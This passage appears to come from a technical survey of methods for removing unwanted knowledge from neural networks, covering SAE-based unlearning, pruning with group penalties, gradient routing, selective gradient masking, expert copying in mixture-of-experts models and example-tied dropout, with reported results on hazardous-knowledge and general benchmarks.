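Redundant latents don't have to be active at the same time. Zhang and Wang describe *feature sharding*, in which several latents write nearly the same direction but in different contexts. In an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". In a sample where they fired 316 and 57 times, they fired together only 7 times. Yet adding either latent's direction to the model's state raised the score of the same next word, "aim", by a similar amount. If a forget set contains only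 one of these contexts, the engineer will miss the other latent. Erasing the first latent's direction would still leave 45 percent of the second direction's squared length, because their cosine similarity was 0.74. It is safer to look for all the latents with similar directions, including those that are inactive on the forget set, and remove them together.

Redundancy is less of a problem for detecting a feature than for removing it, because detection needs only one reliable carrier. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called ARIA, which trains a linear classifier on the latents to recognise when a model is about to use unwanted knowledge. If the classifier's score is above a threshold, the system replaces the answer with "I don't know." Otherwise, the model runs unchanged.

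Li and colleagues prove that the classifier's error rates limit both leakage and damage. If the replacement answer reveals nothing, and the classifier misses 3 percent of the unwanted cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, average leakage is at most 3 percent of its maximum and average damage at most 1 percent. They tested ARIA on hazardous cybersecurity questions from WMDP, a benchmark of dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell significantly, while MMLU scores stayed within 1 percent of the original model's. Three kinds of attack changed the amount of forgetting by less than 1 percent. But the method doesn't remove anything from the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without the classifier.

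*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses latents to change the model's weights. It selects latents that are active much more often, and more strongly, on hazardous text than on harmless text about the same subject. It then fine-tunes the model to make these latents less active on hazardous text while keeping the model's internal states on harmless text close to the original. This addresses redundancy by covering several layers and many latents at once, and polysemanticity by targeting the latents' activity only on hazardous text, so that a mixed latent can remain active on harmless text.

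The table compares CRISP with RMU, an older method that pushes the model's whole internal state on hazardous text towards a random direction. The scores are percent accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, where guessing would score 25, and on ordinary biology questions.

| Model | Questions | Original | RMU | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hazardous biology | 68.3 | 34.5 | 30.9 |
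| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary biology | 76.8 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Hazardous biology | 55.3 | 27.8 | 29.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary biology | 55.3 | 48.8 | 54.5 |

CRISP removed about as much hazardous knowledge as RMU and did much less harm to ordinary biology knowledge, as one would expect from a more selective edit. It was less useful for cybersecurity in Gemma-2-2B, which answered only 33.9 percent of the hazardous questions correctly before the edit. In that case, the original model scored better than the edited one on the CRISP paper's own combined measure of forgetting, knowledge and fluency.

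Two of the latents that CRISP selected in Gemma-2-2B appeared to respond to unrelated topics. One had a label related to flowers but also responded to text about viruses replicating, and another responded both to financial crises and to poisoning and terrorism. The fine-tuning protects the harmless uses of such latents only if those uses appear in the text on which it tries to preserve the model's behavior. Biology abstracts, for example, are unlikely to contain much about financial crises.

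Low activity in the chosen latents doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone. The fine-tuning may have moved it to directions that the autoencoder doesn't detect, or to latents that the search didn't select. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that information may remain in distributed form, and they leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work. Retraining the model on half of the hazardous material and testing it on the other half would show how much of that information is still recoverable.

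## Training a network so that a feature can be deleted

An engineer who controls training can reserve a set of units for the target feature in advance, instead of searching afterwards for the units that carry it. Deleting the reserved units removes the feature cleanly if no other units carry it (*containment*) and if the reserved units carry little else, so the rest of the network works without them (*exclusivity*).

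Neither condition requires one unit per feature. If the target has twenty copies in the set, deleting the set removes them all, but a single copy outside it can preserve the ability. Several target features can also share units within the set, since the engineer wants to remove them all. In the three-unit example, the set {1} is exclusive but doesn't contain all of French, while {1, 2} contains French but also carries citations. If training moved the citation signal from unit 2 to unit 3, deleting units 1 and 2 would remove only French, even though both units carry it.

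### Narrowing a network with a group penalty

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to leave the target out of the training data, so that no unit carries it, but a developer who filters out a simple skill may also lose a harder one that builds on it. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) gives an artificial example. Each input is a string of zeros and ones. The first few positions are switches, and each switch has its own group of positions later in the string. The network has to decide whether the groups whose switches are on contain an odd number of ones in total. With four groups of four positions, 27 of 40 networks trained on both the single groups and the combination learned the combination. None of the 40 trained only on the combination learned it within two billion samples.

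Michaud and colleagues then tried to remove a skill after training. They trained networks with two hidden layers on six groups of three positions. One task combined groups 0, 1 and 2, and another combined groups 3, 4 and 5. They wanted to keep the first combined task and remove the second. They measured how much deleting each hidden neuron changed the loss on the task they wanted to keep, and they pruned the neurons with the smallest effect first.

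Accuracy on the wanted task fell quickly, but 1,000 further training steps on that task could restore it. This is too few steps to learn the task from scratch, so part of the mechanism must have survived the pruning. But even after the heaviest pruning from which the wanted task could recover, the unwanted task could often partly recover too. The result depended strongly on the network's width and random seed. In some networks, the two tasks happened to be separate enough for the same pruning to remove the unwanted one robustly.

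Here polysemanticity can leave some of the unwanted ability in place instead of damaging the wanted one, because the engineer keeps every neuron that the wanted task needs, even those that also serve the unwanted task.

To separate the tasks, Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on the wanted task alone, with a group penalty (also called a group lasso). They minimised

loss on the wanted task + λ Σ_g √(Σᵢ∈g θᵢ²)

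where each group g contains the incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights of one neuron. They used λ = 0.001 and trained for 10,000 steps with 2,000 samples each. They then recalculated the scores and pruned again. The network now tolerated heavier pruning, and they could not recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

The formula suggests why. The penalty pushes each weight towards zero with a force of λθᵢ/‖θ_g‖, where ‖θ_g‖ is the length of the neuron's group of weights. If the wanted task doesn't use a neuron, nothing opposes this force, and ‖θ_g‖ falls at a constant rate to zero. If the wanted task does use it, the neuron survives, but any of its weights that only the unwanted task needs still shrink in proportion to their size. The penalty can therefore remove the unwanted feature from mixed neurons in this setting, although a group penalty can favour mixed neurons when training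 covers both features.

The penalty directly encourages the network to use few neurons for the wanted task. It removes the unwanted task only to the extent that the wanted task doesn't need the same weights. The two tasks in this experiment used different positions in the string, so, unlike Python and Java, they would have gained little from sharing a mechanism. Some of the forgetting may also have come from the 10,000 steps of training on a single task. Training for the same number of steps without the penalty would show how much.

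The results for language models are less encouraging. Michaud and colleagues pruned feed-forward neurons from Llama-3.2-1B to make a smaller model for Python code. Testing each neuron by deleting it would have taken too long, so they estimated its importance from the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight. The group penalty made the model easier to prune, but it was more efficient to prune without the penalty and then train on Python. After a moderate amount of this recovery training, pruning random neurons worked about as well as pruning those with the lowest estimated importance.

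Michaud and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't seem to have separate sets of Python and non-Python neurons, at least none that they could find with their estimate. The recovery training may instead have rebuilt whatever the random pruning had destroyed. They tested the pruned language models only on Python, so we don't know whether the models lost other skills. Similarly, in their experiment with handwritten digits, pruning produced small networks for even digits more efficiently than training new ones did, but they didn't test those networks on odd digits.

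### Controlling which units learn from which data

*Gradient routing* determines in advance which units learn the target. In ordinary training, a backward pass through the network calculates how to change each weight to reduce the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the signals in this pass by a mask that depends on the training example. If component v sends its output to components u, then

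routed gradient at v = Σᵤ α_vu × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

With α = 1 everywhere, this is ordinary training. Setting α to 0 on a connection blocks learning through it for that example but doesn't change the forward pass, which produces the network's output.

They first tried this in a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and reconstructs the pictures from it. They let digits 0 to 4 train only the top half of the code and digits 5 to 9 only the bottom half, and added an L1 penalty on the code. To test whether this kept information about 0 to 4 out of the bottom half, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all the digits from that half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Restricting which digits train each half might not have been enough without the penalty, because a code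 learned from five of the digits also works well for the other five. The L1 penalty presumably helps by reducing the bottom half's response to digits it isn't trained to represent.

For language models, Cloud and colleagues add neurons to some layers, train the model from scratch while directing learning on target text to those neurons, and then delete them. A little further training on other text repairs some of the damage from the deletion. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with stories about forests and trees as the target. When they labelled only some of the target stories, deletion removed more of the target than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data did, even after retraining on 64 target stories. But deletion also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they had routed to the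 added neurons. When they labelled every target story, filtering held up best against retraining.

Routing can outperform filtering on partly labelled data because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Suppose a feature requires h₁ + h₂ = 1, and the engineer has reserved only unit 1 for it. A labelled example changes unit 1, while an unlabelled one changes both units equally. If a fraction q of the examples is unlabelled, h₂ grows q times as fast as h₁, and both stop when their sum reaches 1. Unit 2 then has q/(1 + q) of the signal, or one sixth if 20 percent of the examples are unlabelled. If the engineer had filtered out the labelled examples instead, the network would eventually have learned the whole feature from the remaining 20 percent.

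In a real layer, ordinary units far outnumber reserved ones, so more of the feature would end up outside the reserved set unless the reserved units learn it first and leave little error for the others to correct. The reserved units also have to be active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with one that trains a separate block on labelled target stories and keeps it off for everything else. Deleting this block removed the target only when they had labelled every target story. In gradient routing, masks keep labelled data from training other units, but containing what the network learns from unlabelled data depends on absorption.

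Gradient routing doesn't enforce an exclusive match between a feature and the neurons assigned to it. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so the deletion initially harmed general ability more than the target. After 32 training steps on ordinary text and up to 20 on two biology examples, the remaining increases were 0.18 nats on the biology text and 0.03 on the ordinary text. The increase on biology text shows that the deletion had some lasting effect there. But it corresponds to a fall of only about 17 percent in the typical probability of the correct token, so much of the ability was still there or easy to regain.

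### Training the rest of the network to work alone

Deleting reserved units can damage general ability even if ordinary text never trained them. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) showed this in *Memorization Sinks*, using gradient masks that let repeated stories train only one group of neurons and other stories train only the rest. Deleting the first group harmed performance on new stories more as training went on. They attribute this to *co-adaptation*. All the neurons are active in the forward pass, so each group adjusts to the other's output. For example, if ordinary text requires a total signal of 1 and the reserved neurons supply 0.2, training adjusts the others to supply only 0.8. Deleting the reserved neurons then leaves the signal 0.2 too low.

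*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) deals with this through *selective gradient masking*, which also masks the forward pass. The method reserves some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every block and treats three kinds of text differently.

| Training text | Reserved units in the forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | On | Reserved only |
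| Labelled as other | Off | All others |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

The first rule enforces containment for text labelled as target. The second trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved units, which enforces exclusivity for text labelled as other. Neither rule enforces these properties for unlabelled text, though the engineer hopes both will hold. After training, the engineer sets the reserved weights to zero.

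Shilov and colleagues also mask the gradients of weights instead of activations. The gradient for a neuron's outgoing weight is the neuron's activation times the signal arriving from later in the network. Blocking that signal at the neuron doesn't stop the weight from learning, because the signal has already reached the weight. It also disrupts the training of earlier layers, which depend on the same signal. Masking the weight gradients avoids both problems because the full backward pass runs before the unwanted updates are discarded.

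The experiment used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to be removed. In each block, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons were reserved for biology. Only 10 percent of the non-biology text was labelled "other", and the rest was unlabelled. At any given loss on general text, this model had a higher loss on biology than models trained on filtered data, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed about 5 or 6 percent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

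They then fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it was as good at biology as a model trained on everything. This took 50 steps after RMU and 350 after selective gradient masking. It took 325 steps for a model trained without the articles labelled as biology, and 350 for one trained with the stricter filter. Deleting the reserved units therefore left the model with little more to help it relearn biology than if it had never trained on the labelled articles.

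In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues measured containment by mixing English and Spanish stories and treating Spanish as the target. They left 20 percent of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1 percent of the unlabelled text's effect had leaked outside the set. Larger models leaked less, but the largest had only 64 million parameters. They measured prediction loss throughout, and their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.

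### Modules and experts

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend gradient routing to several targets at once. They add a small feed-forward module to each block for every category of sensitive knowledge, and the label on a training text determines which modules the text updates. A developer can then switch each module on or off for different users. Roland and colleagues report that one such model approximates five models trained separately on filtered data. A fact that belongs to two categories might be stored in both modules, so containment has to hold for each category separately. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary and says it has not used the method in its production models.

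These methods have to begin before the network learns the target. But in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to move knowledge that a trained model already has. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks called experts. In each layer, they copy the eight experts that hazardous text uses most relative to general text, and weaken the originals. Further training on hazardous text updates only the copies, while training on general text updates only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Two additional losses train the router to send hazardous text to the copies and general text elsewhere. Jin and colleagues then delete the copies and apply a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

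The results show that containment is difficult in a trained model. In Intern-S2, accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions was 79.4 percent after the training and 64.3 percent after deletion of the copies. Deleting the same number of random original experts left it at 78.9 percent, so the copies carried hazardous knowledge. MMLU scores were almost the same after either deletion. But 64.3 percent is far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. RMU then lowered the score to 29.6 percent, accounting for about 70 percent of the total fall. When Jin and colleagues put the copied experts back into the cleaned model, accuracy returned to 61.9 percent. Much of the knowledge had evidently been on both sides of the boundary, so deleting one side could not remove it.

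This is partly because REX freezes the attention layers and other shared components during the move, so any hazardous knowledge they hold stays outside the set. The masks control where new learning goes, but the method relies on gradual forgetting for knowledge already in the original experts. Exclusivity was better but not perfect. After the full procedure for biosecurity, ten biology and health subjects accounted for between 57 and 75 percent of the decline in MMLU, though they make up only 15 percent of the questions.

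REX retained most of its effect through 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. In Qwen3.5, accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose from 32.4 to 42.8 percent, compared with a rise from 44.1 to 78.3 percent after RMU alone. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the complete REX model while the copied experts were in place to absorb relevant learning, then deleted those experts. This is a realistic test for a developer who fine-tunes a model before releasing it, but it doesn't show what happens when someone else fine-tunes the released model, which lacks the copied experts.

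### Fixed dropout masks

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) introduced *example-tied dropout*, which keeps some neurons on for every training example. It also assigns each example a small, fixed subset of the remaining neurons, which are on whenever that example appears. After training, the engineer deletes all the neurons outside the always-on group.

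The aim here is to delete a network's memory of particular examples. Maini and colleagues trained image classifiers on data in which they had mislabelled 10 percent of the images. A network can reproduce a wrong label only by memorising the image. The table shows the percentage of training images for which the network gave the label used in training, and its accuracy on new images.

| Dataset | Wrongly labelled, before and after deletion | Correctly labelled, before and after | New images, before and after |
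|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 99.3 → 3.1 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 → 0.1 | 100 → 99.2 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6 → 1.4 | 99.9 → 95.8 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

Most of the images that the network lost despite their having kept their original labels were unusual, ambiguous or already mislabelled in the dataset. Ordinary dropout did not prevent memorisation, since a CIFAR-10 network trained with it still reproduced 99.5 percent of the wrong labels.

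Fixed masks have the opposite effect from random ones because a unit is always on for its own examples. In the dropout penalty's factor (1 − θ)/θ, θ is now the probability that a unit is on when a feature is needed. For the memory of an example, that example's own units have θ = 1, so the penalty is zero and spreading the memory over more units cannot reduce it. A general feature occurs in many examples with different masks. If each reserved unit is on for 30 percent of them, and the masks use ordinary dropout's rescaling, the factor is 2.3 for that unit and zero for a unit that is always on. The masks therefore favour placing general features in the always-on units, which makes exclusivity more likely but does not guarantee it.

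Containment is less secure, because every example also trains the always-on units. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, increasing their share of the network from 10 to 60 percent raised the proportion of wrong labels that survived deletion from 2.8 to 6.9 percent, and raised accuracy on correctly labelled images from 86.9 to 95.0 percent. Isolated memories may also be unusually easy to remove. In an ordinary network, Maini and colleagues had to silence about 5 neurons on average to change the prediction for a wrongly labelled image, compared with about 16 for a correctly labelled one.

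Ghosal and colleagues adapted the idea to language models, calling the reserved neurons *memorisation sinks*. They wanted a model to learn from repeated text without memorising it word for word. Each text has an identifier that determines which sinks are on, so every repetition uses the same ones. In ordinary training, a network partly forgets a repeated text while it trains on others, then learns it again at the next repetition. Other texts use a given sink less often than they use the shared neurons, so they overwrite less of what it has learned. The memory accumulates in the sinks, which leaves less for the shared neurons to relearn each time. Repeated text still trains the shared neurons, and the method relies on this accumulation to keep the memorised text in the sinks.

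Ghosal and colleagues tested models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text mixed with repeated children's stories. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on memorised stories and the loss on new ones. Without the sinks, the models predicted new stories at least as well as models that had seen each story only once. Much of the memorisation remained, and they have not tested whether an attacker could extract it.

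The masks also have to be consistent. In smaller experiments, the method still worked when 10 percent of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but not nearly as well when half did. It also failed when each text activated 70 percent of the sinks instead of 30 percent, probably because other texts then overwrote those sinks too often. Ghosal and colleagues suggest assigning masks by topic to make whole subjects removable. Containment might then be harder, because texts on the same subject reinforce each other, so the shared neurons would lose less of what those texts have in common.
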